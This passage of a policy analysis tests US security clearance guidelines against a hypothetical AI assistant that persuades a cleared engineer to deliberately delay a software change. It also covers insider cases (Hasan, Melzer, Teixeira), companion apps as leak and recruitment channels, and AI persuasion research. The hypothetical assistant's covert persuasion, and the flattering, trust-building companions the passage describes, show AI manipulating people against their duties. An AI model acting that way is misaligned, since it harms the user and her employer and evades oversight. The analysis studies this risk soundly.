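They concluded that Guidelines B, C and L may serve mainly to identify people on whom an outsider could impose a conflict, since many people with several loyalties feel no conflict of their own. This fits the test case well, except that the outsider is not foreign. The engineer has no conflict with her employer until the assistant asks for the delay, and she may not feel one even then.

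### The proposed risk scale

The reviewers wanted adjudicators to combine the evidence from all four guidelines on one ten-level scale. The scale is based on three judgments: which group the person identifies with, whether the tie rests on values or exchange, and whether the other group's relations with the United States are friendly or hostile.

| Level | Identity | Tie to the United States | Tie to the other group | Other group's relations with the US |
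|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest risk) | American | Values | None | Not applicable |
| 2 | American | Exchange | None | Not applicable |
| 3 | Mixed | Values | Exchange | Friendly |
| 4 | Mixed | Exchange | Values | Friendly |
| 5 | Mixed | Values | Exchange | Hostile |
| 6 | Mixed | Exchange | Values | Hostile |
| 7 | Other | None | Exchange | Friendly |
| 8 | Other | None | Values | Friendly |
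| 9 | Other | None | Exchange | Hostile |
| 10 (highest risk) | Other | None | Values | Hostile |

The other group need not be foreign. The reviewers gave the Ku Klux Klan as a domestic example, so the scale is broader than Guidelines B and C on this point.

It would still misjudge the engineer. Her record puts her at level 1, the lowest risk. If an adjudicator learned of her cause and counted it as a second identity, she would not fit any level, because each mixed level pairs a tie based on values with one based on exchange, and both of hers are based on values. This omission is serious because a benign-looking recruiter would seek out people who sincerely care about both their country and a cause.

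Deciding which domestic groups are hostile is also difficult. Adjudicators can consult expert assessments of the intelligence threat from a foreign country, but officials rating a US campaign group that opposes a defense program would be judging their own critics. The reviewers presented the scale as an illustration that needed more work, and these problems suggest that substantial work remained.

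### What SEAD 4 adopted

The Director of National Intelligence signed SEAD 4 about seven years after the review. The directive contains few of the larger changes proposed in the review and the later synthesis.

| Proposal | Made in | Position in SEAD 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Merge Guideline L into Guideline B | 2009 review | They remain separate |
| Add a guideline of basic qualifications, for facts that disqualify as a matter of policy | 2009 review | Not included |
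| Use a ten-level risk scale | 2009 review | Adjudicators make an "overall common sense judgment" |
| Rename Guideline A "Acts against the United States" and treat allegiance as a matter for several guidelines | Synthesis | The title is still "Allegiance to the United States" |
| Add a Guideline N on falsification and failure to cooperate | Synthesis | The list still ends at M |

Keeping Guideline L separate was probably the better choice. The reviewers argued that working for a foreign organization is just another foreign tie, which is true of most of the guideline. But they noted one significant exception, a condition that also covers work for domestic organizations and could apply to a campaign volunteer in the test case. If that condition had been placed under the heading "Foreign Influence", adjudicators might well have read it as limited to foreign organizations, as they might with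 condition 7(d).

The synthesis also criticized the older text for confining allegiance to a fixed set of extreme acts. SEAD 4 is slightly broader, since the opening paragraph of Guideline A counts "placing the welfare or interests of another country above those of the United States" as a negative indicator. The new indicator is still limited to countries, although an outside expert at one of the workshops had suggested rethinking authority because "it's not necessarily nation-based".

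## Insiders who acted without a foreign intelligence service

Herbig's counts of spies stop in 2007. Three later US military cases come closer to the test case because no foreign intelligence service directed the insider. Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist, wrote to an extremist cleric and later killed 13 people at an Army base. Ethan Melzer, an Army private, gave details of his unit to an online extremist network so that others could ambush the unit. Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified information in online chat rooms without any recruiter.

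Hasan served before SEAD 3 and SEAD 4 took effect, but the criteria then were very similar, and his case has by far the fullest public record.

### What Hasan wrote and what the FBI did with it

Hasan was born in Virginia, had been on active duty since 1995, and held a Secret clearance. On December 17, 2008, he used a form on the website of Anwar al-Awlaki, a cleric living in Yemen, to ask about Muslims in the US military. He mentioned soldiers who had killed other US soldiers, and asked whether al-Awlaki would consider them martyrs if they died. By mid-June 2009 he had sent 16 messages and received two personal replies, neither of which mentioned violence. In one, al-Awlaki declined to present an essay prize. In the other, he welcomed Hasan's offer of financial help and promised to look out for a wife for him.

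Hasan opened fire at Fort Hood, Texas, on November 5, 2009, the month he was due to deploy to Afghanistan. A court-martial sentenced him to death in 2013.

The FBI had all 18 messages before the attack. Its director asked William Webster, a former director of both the FBI and the CIA, to find out what had gone wrong, and the Webster Commission published its final report in 2012. According to the report, an agent and an analyst in San Diego were investigating al-Awlaki when Hasan's first message arrived, and they saw at once that the writer might be a soldier. A colleague found Hasan in a Defense Department database but misread "Comm Officer", short for commissioned officer, as "communications officer". The agent feared that a communications officer might be able to read the FBI's intelligence reports, so he did not circulate a report. On January 7, 2009, he instead sent a routine request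 to the FBI's Washington field office, which could decide what to do.

A supervisor in Washington took seven weeks to assign the request to a Defense Department investigator on the office's terrorism task force. The investigator first read it on May 27, 90 days after the assignment, and finished his work on it in four hours. He learned from the clearance database that Hasan had recently passed a reinvestigation. He also read personnel records in which superiors praised Hasan's research on Islam and military service, and concluded that the messages were part of that research. He and his supervisor decided not to interview Hasan or contact his commanders because they thought this could expose the al-Awlaki investigation and harm Hasan's career.

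The San Diego agent thought this response was "slim". He had a colleague question it, without result, and dropped the matter. The colleague recalled the Washington investigator saying in a phone call that his office did not interview every Muslim who visited extremist websites. The investigator did not recall the call.

Meanwhile, 14 more messages from Hasan and both of al-Awlaki's replies had reached San Diego, and nobody there connected them with the January request. In one, sent on May 31, Hasan wrote that an argument for suicide bombing against enemy soldiers seemed to make sense to him. The agent marked it as not of interest. The agent relied mainly on memory and notes to link messages, and the analyst had not added Hasan to his spreadsheet. The two men had reviewed more than 20,000 documents by mid-June. The Washington investigator did not know the message database existed, so his response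 wrongly described Hasan's messages as unanswered.

### What the Army knew

Hasan's colleagues had been hearing his opinions for two years. Lieberman and Collins (2011), in *A Ticking Time Bomb*, the report of a Senate investigation that they led, took their title from a phrase that two officers had used about him. The Senate Homeland Security Committee, for which they wrote it, found that Hasan had done the following within little more than a year:

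- He prepared three projects on violent extremist themes when he should have been covering medical subjects. An instructor stopped one presentation after two minutes because the class was protesting.
- He justified suicide bombing in class at least twice, according to classmates.
- He told several classmates that his religion took precedence over the Constitution.
- He wrote three times that Muslim Americans in the military might kill fellow service members.

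Some classmates reported him, but his superiors did not discipline him, refer him to counterintelligence officials or try to discharge him. They gave various reasons. One thought he was devout but not an extremist, some cited academic freedom, and others thought his projects would help the Army understand Islam. An officer who had reported him blamed "political correctness", but none of the superiors gave that as a reason.

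Hasan's formal evaluations were positive, even though the directors of his two training programs ranked him in the bottom quarter and he often failed to turn up for work. One evaluation placed him "among the better" fellows in his program and credited his work on Islamic faith with "extraordinary potential to inform national policy". The Washington investigator relied on evaluations like this one, so the Army's misleading record reassured the FBI. Because the FBI did not share Hasan's messages to al-Awlaki, his superiors never learned of them.

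Lieberman and Collins concluded that the FBI and the Defense Department together had enough information to detect Hasan's radicalization. A panel that the Director of National Intelligence convened in 2010 also found several missed opportunities, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Lessons from the 2009 Fort Hood Shooting*. The Webster Commission was more forgiving and found mistakes but no misconduct. It judged that the field offices acted reasonably in not telling the Defense Department, since no policy required them to, but it called the lack of such a policy unreasonable.

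Accounts also differ on how alarming the messages were. The national security blog emptywheel (2012) argued that their content would not have stood out in the mass of raw intelligence such investigations produce. On this view, the FBI should have acted because the writer was a military officer, the recipient was a suspected accomplice in the September 11 attacks, and Hasan kept trying to get his attention. This is persuasive, since the San Diego team picked out the first message largely because it mentioned the military, and the team dismissed most of the later ones after reading them.

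If that is right, an investigator in the test case who learned that the engineer had been talking to a popular AI assistant would have no reason to suspect the assistant, and would have to judge the conversations by their content alone. Research that the Webster Commission reviewed suggests that this is hard. Trained reviewers find only about 75 percent of the relevant documents in a collection. In one older study, lawyers and other professionals searched 40,000 documents about a train accident and believed they had found more than 75 percent of the relevant ones, but they had found about 20 percent.

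### How today's definitions would class al-Awlaki

Al-Awlaki was a US citizen, born in New Mexico in 1971. He went to school in Yemen, returned to the United States to study, and worked as an imam in San Diego and Virginia. He moved to England in 2002 and to Yemen in 2004. He counts as foreign under some current rules but not others.

| Rule | Whom it covers | Al-Awlaki |
|---|---|---|
| SEAD 3, ties to foreign nationals | People who are not US citizens or nationals | Not covered |
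| SF-86, Section 19 | The same | Not covered |
| SEAD 4, condition 7(a) | Citizens or residents of a foreign country | Covered, because he lived in Yemen |
| SEAD 3 and SEAD 4, foreign intelligence entity | Foreign organizations and persons conducting intelligence activities, international terrorists included | Probably covered |
| SEAD 4, conditions 4(b) and 4(c) | Those who attempt terrorism, or advocate force against the government | Covered |

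The two rules on foreign nationals would not require a clearance holder to report writing to al-Awlaki every day, because he was an American. An adjudicator who found out could still hold the correspondence against her as contact with a resident of a foreign country. The same would be true of any other American who recruits from abroad.

The definition of a foreign intelligence entity is better read as covering foreign organizations and foreign persons, and an American in Yemen is not obviously a foreign person. But the definition expressly includes international terrorists, without limiting them by nationality. It is still unclear when he became one. In 2009 the FBI's Washington office regarded him as merely an inspiration to extremists, and the FBI fully understood his operational ambitions only after a man tried to bomb an airliner on Christmas Day that year.

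The definition also covers suspected entities, so al-Awlaki probably met it earlier. The FBI's San Diego office was already investigating him as a suspected recruiter. In October 2008, seven weeks before Hasan's first message, a senior Homeland Security official had publicly called him an al Qaeda supporter who encouraged terrorist attacks, as Lieberman and Collins noted. Under today's SEAD 3, Hasan would therefore have had to report the contact if he knew or suspected what al-Awlaki was. Given what Hasan asked him, it is hard to believe that he did not at least suspect it. However, al-Awlaki had also built a mainstream audience with his early lectures and answered questions about divorce and fasting, so a clearance holder who wrote to him about Ramadan could honestly have suspected nothing.

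If al-Awlaki had preached the same sermons from Ohio, with no link to a foreign group, condition 7(a) would not apply, and he would almost certainly not be a foreign intelligence entity. Only Guideline A, the allegiance criterion, would still cover him, because he advocated violence.

### Why no criterion stopped Hasan

Guideline A, as now worded, fits Hasan well, both for his sympathy with al-Awlaki and for his defense of suicide bombing. Today's SEAD 3 would also require his classmates to report conduct that raised doubts about his eligibility. Some of them reported him to superiors in 2007 and 2008, before he first wrote to al-Awlaki.

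The problem was that the facts did not reach an adjudicator who could have applied the criteria, not how the criteria were worded. The Washington investigator consulted the clearance database but passed nothing on to the people responsible for Hasan's clearance. Today's continuous vetting searches terrorism records, but it would probably have helped little because the FBI had judged that he was not involved in terrorism.

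The financial criterion would not have helped either, because Hasan was offering money to the man who influenced him, not taking it. He described his financial situation as his "biggest strength" and asked twice for a way to donate by check or money order, so that some donors could keep their privacy.

Lieberman and Collins also criticized the FBI for asking whether Hasan was engaged in terrorist activity rather than whether he was becoming someone who might be. The broader question would have been better to ask about a military officer who wrote to al-Awlaki about killing soldiers. Asking it as a general practice has a drawback, because, as the Webster Commission stated, radicalism is not a crime and the Constitution protects thoughts and words associated with extremism.

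### Ethan Melzer

Melzer adopted his cause before he enlisted. He joined the Army in about 2018 as part of an "insight role", according to a Justice Department statement quoted in Raw Story's *Neo-Nazi soldier who planned to ambush army unit jailed for attempted murder*. The term comes from the Order of Nine Angles, an occult neo-Nazi group that also supports jihadist violence. VICE describes the group as international and says it encourages followers to join other organizations, get information and training from them, and undermine them from within.

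Melzer served in Italy with the 173rd Airborne Brigade. He allegedly began plotting in 2020, when the Army told him he would move to a sensitive base in Turkey, according to the military news site Task & Purpose. He sent members of the group an encrypted message about his unit's size, weapons, expected routes and defenses, Courthouse News reported. Prosecutors alleged that he wanted to cause a "mass casualty" attack on his unit, according to the Department of Justice's announcement of his indictment, *U.S. Army Soldier Charged with Terrorism Offenses for Planning Deadly Ambush*. Authorities arrested him in Italy in May 2020, before any attack took place.

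He pleaded guilty in June 2022 to attempting to murder US service members, supporting terrorists and illegally transmitting national defense information, as Army Times (2023) reported. A federal judge sentenced him to 45 years in prison, the maximum.

The Army's vetting records on Melzer do not appear to be public, and it is unclear whether he held a clearance. If he did, Guideline A would have disqualified him from the beginning. He associated with, and acted for, an organization that advocated violence, which satisfies 4(c) regardless of where its members came from. Once he planned the attack, 4(a) applied as well. His message would also have breached Guideline K, on protected information.

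It is less certain that his contacts would count as foreign. The group is international, and its members' support for terrorism may make them "international terrorists" and so a foreign intelligence entity. But people who meet in encrypted chats may not know where their correspondents live. If the members were Americans with no foreign direction, Guideline B would hardly have applied to an ambush of American soldiers. The elicitation clause in SEAD 3 would still have covered any member who asked him for protected details about his unit.

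These reporting duties would not have exposed him earlier, because they rely on the clearance holder's cooperation. SEAD 3 can prompt a loyal person to report a contact they are unsure about, but not someone who enlisted in order to betray his unit. He also had every reason to hide his allegiance from other soldiers.

### Jack Teixeira

Teixeira worked for the 102nd Intelligence Wing at Otis Air National Guard Base on Cape Cod. The Justice Department charged him in April 2023 with sharing classified information online. He pleaded guilty, and in November 2024 a federal judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

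Separately from the criminal case, the Air Force Inspector General examined the wing's compliance with policy and the unit's working environment, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera's Unit*. In a report released on December 11, 2023, the Inspector General concluded that Teixeira had acted alone, but that a "lack of supervision" had enabled him, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Report Faults Lax Security Culture in Unit of Airman*. Members of his unit, including some of its leaders, knew of as many as four instances of questionable activity, and a smaller number had a more complete picture. They did not stop him or raise their concerns above the squadron.

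Benjamin (2023), in *Air Force Inspector General Releases Report on Discord Leaks*, summarized the main causes as the unit's poor security culture and an intentional failure by some members to report what they knew. Better training might help co-workers who do not know how to report odd behavior, but it will not persuade people who understand their duty and choose not to report.

The criteria covered this conduct. Sharing classified information with anyone who has no right to it breaches Guideline K, whatever the motive. The SEAD 3 duty to report on colleagues also applied. The foreign criteria were irrelevant because the evidence was about what he did at work and nobody had steered him into doing it.

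The Air National Guard disciplined 15 members, from sergeants to colonels, for dereliction of duty after they failed to act, according to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members in wake of Discord* (2023). The Guard also relieved the wing's commander, Colonel Sean Riley, and the Air Force reassigned the intelligence group's work to other organizations. Such penalties may make supervisors elsewhere more willing to report, but nobody seems to have measured this.

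### The three cases beside the test case

The table compares the three men with the engineer in the main version of the test case.

| Insider | Was the other party foreign? | Did anyone recruit? | What could others have noticed in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan | By residence, not by citizenship | Al-Awlaki urged violence publicly, but the Webster Commission found no evidence that he directed Hasan | The contact, which the FBI saw, and his opinions at work |
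| Melzer | Partly, since the network was international | The network encouraged followers to infiltrate organizations | The message about his unit, which was already a serious crime |
| Teixeira | There was no other party behind his actions | No | His conduct at work |
| The engineer | No | Yes, the assistant | The delayed software change, if a colleague realizes it was deliberate |

Hasan's case is the closest to the engineer's in how the influence worked. Hasan approached al-Awlaki over the Internet, and al-Awlaki neither paid nor threatened him, and asked for no secrets. Hasan's ordinary background check was clean. But al-Awlaki barely answered him, and nearly all the persuasion came from published sermons and Hasan's own reading, whereas the assistant replies to the engineer every evening and adapts its arguments to her. It is debatable whether al-Awlaki was a recruiter, since a recruiter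 has to deliberately bring a person to act against her duties, and he did this for his audience in general but perhaps never for Hasan in particular. An FBI subject claimed in 2011 that al-Awlaki had boasted of advising Hasan to kill soldiers, but the Webster Commission found no evidence that he had.

Hasan's cause was also more visible than the engineer's. He defended suicide bombing to a room of officers, so his colleagues had good reason to worry long before he bought a gun. The engineer favors stricter software testing, and her colleagues would probably agree with her if she gave a lecture about it at work.

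Jerrold Post, a psychiatrist who advised the Webster Commission, described violent radicals as shaped by a collective identity, which leaders strengthen by naming a common enemy. An AI assistant could perhaps act as the leader, but the engineer has no group and no enemy, which is a reason to doubt that findings about terrorists apply to her. It may also mean that she would not show the usual outward signs, such as withdrawing from old friends to seek out fellow believers.

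Melzer resembles the engineer least. He was committed to his cause before he enlisted, so a better investigation at that point might have kept him out. The engineer was loyal when she got her clearance and still thinks she is. Even a perfect investigation then would have found nothing, because the assistant had not yet spoken to her. The one useful similarity is that the network wanted his unit harmed and used information only as a means to that end. If Melzer could have arranged the harm himself, he would not have needed to disclose anything, and the disclosure was one of the crimes he was convicted of.

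Teixeira had no recruiter, but his case is the best guide to what would happen at step 3. In both cases, the only warning sign is the insider's behavior at work, which only colleagues are in a position to notice. Teixeira's colleagues had up to four chances, and they still did not take the matter above the squadron. The engineer's colleagues would have one chance, a late software change that she could explain in many innocent ways.

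Commissions investigate disasters, so successful reports by colleagues leave much less of a record, and these cases can't show how often colleagues speak up in time. In both the Hasan and Teixeira cases, though, somebody in authority held facts that fit an existing criterion and did not pass them to an adjudicator. Hasan's classmates told his superiors, who did nothing, and the FBI had his messages. Teixeira's supervisors were among those who already knew. The engineer's employer would hold no such facts until step 3, because her opinions and her letter fit no criterion.

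## AI companion apps and clearance holders

Companion apps are the closest match to the assistant in the test case among AI products already in wide use. A companion app is a chatbot with a lasting persona, such as a friend, lover or therapist, that its user talks to day after day. In *Stealing Hearts, and Data*, Browning (2026) ranks therapy and companionship as the leading use of generative chatbots in 2025 and puts the number of users in the hundreds of millions. Some of these users almost certainly hold clearances.

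A clearance holder may tell an AI companion app information she should not disclose. A foreign intelligence service may use the app to study or influence her. Months of conversation may also change what she believes and does, with no outsider involved. Most warnings do not distinguish these three dangers, but the current criteria cover some much better than others.

### What John Berry reported

John Berry, a lawyer who has represented clearance holders for more than 25 years, wrote about companion apps in ClearanceJobs in May 2026. He does not think using one is disqualifying in itself. He sees a concern under Guideline M (computer use) when an app collects personal data or the user types in work material. He expects extra scrutiny of platforms with foreign owners or foreign servers. Under the personal conduct guideline, he thinks relying excessively on a companion, or telling it highly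 sensitive things, could raise questions about "susceptibility to manipulation".

Guideline M covers only part of the concern about companion apps. It applies to people who break rules about information technology, and a clearance holder who tells an app on her own phone about her marriage has broken none. Condition 16(e) of Guideline E, on conduct that leaves a person open to exploitation, is a better basis for concern in her case.

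Berry's remark about manipulation is the closest to the test case, because it would make the bond itself a concern. SEAD 4 gives it limited support, since 16(e) does not cover someone who is merely open to an argument. It might cover a secret romance with a chatbot if the clearance holder feared exposure, but not nightly talks about software testing. Berry's own example of a dangerous bond also ends with coercion "by a foreign power".

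He adds, in a single sentence, that questions about AI use already come up in his firm's intelligence community cases. He does not specify which agencies ask, whether they ask about companions or AI tools in general, or whether anyone has lost a clearance over the answers. SEAD 3 does not require a holder to report a chatbot, so an adjudicator might learn of the app only by asking. A false answer would breach Guideline E no matter who made the app.

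### Leaks to the app

Berry's most detailed example is a leak by a clearance holder who uses a chatbot to organize tasks and draft summaries. She types in more and more detail, believing this is harmless, but her agency later decides that some of the information should never have gone to an outside platform.

Remaya Campbell (2023), an intelligence analyst, had already called this kind of person an "unwitting leaker" in *Chatbot Honeypot*, an opinion piece for Scientific American. She argues that companions may appeal especially to cleared staff, who are not allowed to discuss their work, or the strain of it, with anyone in their private lives. When she set up her own companion, it asked her that same morning what she did for a living. She had spent almost no time finding out which company had built it or where.

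Companion apps keep much of what users tell them. Brigham, Qin and Kohno, in *Risks in the AI Companion App Ecosystem*, counted 489 companion apps in the Apple and Google stores and examined 30 of them. Developers of apps in the study reported collecting or sharing users' interactions and using conversations and photos to train AI models. Even the gender a user picks for a companion can reveal the user's sexual orientation.

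People with security responsibilities also share sensitive information with ordinary chatbots. In January 2026, Politico reported that the acting head of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, had uploaded sensitive files to the public version of ChatGPT (Hacker News discussion, *CISA’s acting head uploaded sensitive files into public version of ChatGPT*, 2026).

The criteria cover leaks of work material well, since Guidelines K and M apply whether the app is American or foreign. A holder can mitigate an accidental breach under Guideline K if she reported it promptly, it was not part of a pattern, and there is no evidence of compromise. The last condition could be hard to establish if the company has stored her text or trained a model on it.

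Campbell mentions nude pictures that users send to a companion believing nobody will see them. An adjudicator could consider these under Guideline D (sexual behavior) or paragraph 16(e) if someone could use them against the clearance holder, but most secrets that users share are less useful to a blackmailer.

### A foreign service behind the app

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit that makes recommendations on American competitiveness in AI, has argued in a Substack post that hostile intelligence services could use companions to recruit spies. According to NewsUSA's *What AI Companions Mean for National Security*, a summary of that post, companions gain trust in three ways:

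- They agree with users and flatter them, even when the users are wrong.
- They ask about the user's well-being and sometimes answer a confidence with a similar "revelation" of their own.
- They give users a false sense that nobody else will learn what they have said.

SCSP also proposed bans and labels for such apps, and suggested that the United States explore companions for its own intelligence gathering.

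In SpyCast's *AI Companions May Be China's Next Recruitment Tool* (2026), Chip Usher, who spent 32 years at the CIA and now works on intelligence for SCSP, explained why AI companions would appeal to an intelligence service. A case officer, the intelligence officer who finds and runs human sources, can meet only so many people in a day, while a computer system can reach tens of thousands. Much of a case officer's early work is learning what a person wants and fears, and companion apps collect that information. Usher estimates that Talkie, which he and his interviewer treat as a Chinese app, has about 11 million users in the United States.

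This argument is plausible but has little evidence behind it so far. Usher worries that Chinese services are considering disguised commercial apps and may soon deploy them, but he names no case and has no specific evidence that North Korea does this. Roman Rozhavsky, the FBI's head of counterintelligence, has warned that foreign services now rely largely on virtual recruitment, according to Steptoe's *FBI Warns of Evolving Tactics in Trade Secret Theft and Economic Espionage*. Officers can recruit this way through ordinary messages, without companion apps.

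If US counterintelligence found a foreign service behind a companion, Guideline B would apply to the holder as it does in the test case variant with a hidden foreign service. A campaign aimed at all of a companion's users would be harder to classify. ChinaTalk's *The US-China AI Companion Race* argues that a state with access to a popular companion could "turn the dials" and shift the opinions of a rival country's voters. Condition 7(h) requires signs that representatives of a foreign country are acting to increase the vulnerability "of the individual", so a clearance holder whom such a campaign reached along with 11 million other people might argue that nobody was trying to make her in particular more vulnerable.

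### The app's own influence

An AI companion can affect its user even if no data leaks and no foreign intelligence service is involved. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, warned in July 2026 that companions influence people over months or years, which creates openings for manipulation "or ideological influence" (FDD 2026).

The evidence on the effects of prolonged use is mixed. HSToday's *The Human-AI Cognitive Relationship* cites a controlled study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab that linked longer or heavier use to more loneliness, more emotional dependence and less socializing for some users. Lonely people may also use chatbots more, so the association does not show how much harm the chatbots caused. The article also cites a 2025 RAND analysis of AI-related psychosis. RAND's leading hypothesis was that a flattering chatbot and a vulnerable user reinforce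 each other's mistaken beliefs, but it cautioned that the case evidence was sparse and uneven.

Such a loop would matter less for the engineer than it might seem, because a chatbot that mostly agrees with its user will harden a belief the user already holds. The assistant in the test case gave the engineer a new worry. That takes persuasion, and the evidence on AI persuasion is separate.

If heavy use did impair a holder's judgment, Guideline I, Psychological Conditions, could apply. Under SEAD 4 (ODNI, 2017), it covers behavior that casts doubt on a person's judgment or stability and may indicate an emotional, mental or personality condition. It does not require a diagnosis, but an adjudicator should consult a mental health professional. Berry does not mention this guideline. It would fit a holder whose chatbot had convinced her that her colleagues were spying on her, but not the engineer,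 whose worry about untested software is reasonable.

Guideline I also bars adjudicators from drawing a negative inference solely from mental health counseling. SEAD 4 doesn't define counseling, and many people use companion apps for something like therapy. A clearance holder could argue that the rule protects her conversations with an app, but she would probably lose because the rest of the guideline assumes qualified professionals. Still, penalizing her for those conversations might discourage others from seeking any help.

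China's first rules on AI companions took effect on July 15, 2026, and they target emotional dependency regardless of what the chatbot says, according to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*. On the same day, the country's two largest AI platforms shut down their customized personas, which millions of people had used. FDD notes that the rules list national security as a core objective and apply to services in China's domestic market. The rules would therefore not protect an American clearance holder who uses a Chinese companion app outside China, and neither SEAD 3 nor SEAD 4 treats dependency on a chatbot as a concern in its own right.

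### Guidance and decided cases

There is no known public guidance telling clearance holders how to treat companion apps, and no known clearance decision about one. Berry's sentence about intelligence community cases is the closest thing to a precedent, but he cites no decision. Intelligence agencies generally do not publish their clearance decisions, so a ruling could exist without outside lawyers knowing of it.

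Campbell wrote in 2023 that there were no counterintelligence guidelines for users of chatbot apps. Since then, officials have mostly addressed particular foreign products and the data they collect. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that the House of Representatives restricted the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek on House devices in early 2025 because attackers were using it to spread malicious software. The FBI issued a warning in 2026 about Chinese apps and user data (TechRepublic, *New FBI Warning*). Neither the restriction nor the warning addresses users' attachment to chatbots.

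Agencies also have their own rules on AI at work. According to Berry, some allow limited use of approved tools, others prohibit certain platforms, and employees do not always know when the rules change. A clearance holder can follow all of these rules and still use a companion app at home every evening.

### To whom a chatbot belongs

Guideline B applies to a chatbot only if it has some foreign connection. Berry mentions ownership and hosting as possible reasons for scrutiny, but SEAD 4 contains no test for a program's nationality. The connection could come from the developer that built the app, the operator that runs it, the host whose computers store the conversations, or the language model that writes the replies. One company may provide all four.

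If an app's developer is based in China, the Chinese state is potentially involved too. The Center for Internet Security's *The Chinese Communist Party (CCP)* lists the relevant laws, including a 2023 revision that obliges all citizens and organizations to assist the government in counterespionage. Users may not know who developed their app, and with hundreds on sale, adjudicators may not know either. Some developers are easy to trace. MiniMax, a Chinese company now known for its video and music generators, began with companion apps, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Boyfriends*.

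The operator matters most for influence, because it could change the companion, including its opinions, without telling users. Usher became interested in companions after the manufacturer of a music device in his ten-year-old son's bedroom made it conversational with an update, without telling customers. His son soon called the device his most sympathetic friend.

A foreign server matters mainly because a foreign government may be able to read what is on it. China's 2017 Cybersecurity Law requires critical infrastructure companies to store data in the country and give intelligence services access to it as needed. Conversations stored in Ireland carry much less risk. A foreign app is still foreign if it uses American servers. TikTok moved part of its operations for US users to Oracle-led servers after the United States threatened a ban, according to TechRepublic. Such an arrangement protects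 stored data, but it would not by itself stop a foreign operator from steering conversations.

If a US company builds a companion app on a Chinese model and runs the model on its own computers, no foreign party receives the conversations. The Chinese developer might have trained the model to favor certain opinions, but a downloaded file is not a foreign contact, and the user has no dealings with the developer. Guideline B would probably not apply unless there were evidence that the developer had built in such a bias to exploit users who hold clearances.

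Condition 7(i) in ODNI's *Security Executive Agent Directive 4* (2017) is the best fit for a Chinese-run companion app. It covers conduct that may make a person vulnerable to exploitation, pressure or coercion "by a foreign person, group, government, or country". The holder does not need to have a foreign friend, and an adjudicator does not have to show that anyone has exploited her. The condition applies "especially" while she is abroad, so it also covers conduct in the United States. Giving a Chinese company months of private confessions plausibly qualifies, because the company could use them and the Chinese government could demand them.

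The results below assume that the clearance holder has told the app private things that someone could use against her. They are based on a reading of the criteria, since no published decision has tested that reading.

| Companion app | Who could read or steer the conversations | Foreign influence | Other criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-run | A Chinese company, and the Chinese government through it | Yes, under 7(i) | D and E for the private secrets; K and M if she enters protected information |
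| US-run, on foreign servers | The US company; the host country might be able to read them | Arguable if the host country is hostile; weak if it is an ally | The same |
| US-run, with a Chinese model | The US company | Probably not | The same |
| Wholly American | The US company | No | The same |

The first and last rows differ because of who could exploit the confessions. With a wholly American app, an adjudicator can consider only whether she entered protected information, broke a rule about computers, or left herself open to blackmail. Neither result depends on how much the app has influenced her.

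So if the engineer's assistant were openly Chinese-run, Guideline B could apply at step 1 because of what she had told it, even if it never mentioned public safety. She would still have no duty to report it under SEAD 3. Deleting the app would also help her less than ending the relationship helped the technician and the translator, because the company may keep the transcript after the contact ends.

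An app's owner can also change while a clearance holder is still using it. If a Chinese company bought the American firm behind the engineer's assistant, it would acquire any conversations the firm had kept. The sale could immediately make her exposure a foreign influence matter, although she had done nothing new and might not have heard of the sale.

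## Attempts by AI systems to influence people

The popularity of companion apps shows that people will talk to software for months, but that alone does not make the rest of the test case realistic. Experiments with real people are good evidence that AI systems can change opinions, and there is some evidence that users will campaign for a model they like. The evidence that an AI system would push an employee to breach a duty comes almost entirely from simulations.

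### Changing people's minds

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or person arguing for it, and then rated it again. These conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI model about a neutral topic.

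The AI models were more persuasive than every group of people tested. They moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary online workers did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers, 5.6 points further than the top performers in a persuasion tournament, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research, and they could win up to £1,000. Among participants who opposed the proposal at the start, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI model, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a person.

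The models' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had practiced against them. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell whether a partner's claims were accurate. The engineer maintains software for a living, so she could check some of what the assistant told her, but this would probably help her only a little. The models' lead over people was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less.

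In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after a conversation with an AI model or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for that charity for years. The model raised the average gift by 21 pence over the control group, and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

When the researchers surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect on opinions was no longer detectable, nor was either group's effect on donations. A single conversation is therefore unlikely to change someone's mind for long. But the engineer talks to her assistant every evening, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it.

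The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to an AI model, whereas the engineer knows that she is. This may matter less than one would expect, since earlier research has not found that labeling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive. A bigger difference is that the researchers instructed the models to persuade, so the experiments measure how well a model argues for an assigned position, not whether it would take up a cause by itself. A company that owned a popular assistant could give it such an instruction, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that suppliers of persuasive AI could gain influence by choosing which positions their models argue for.

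### Taking up a model's cause

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT on August 7, 2025. Many users protested, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days. In late January 2026 it announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on February 13. Users campaigned against both decisions under the hashtag #keep4o.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) examined 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or confidant, and about 13 percent expressed dependence on it for work. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". The posts came from only 381 accounts, some of them automated, and people who post in public may exaggerate their grief.

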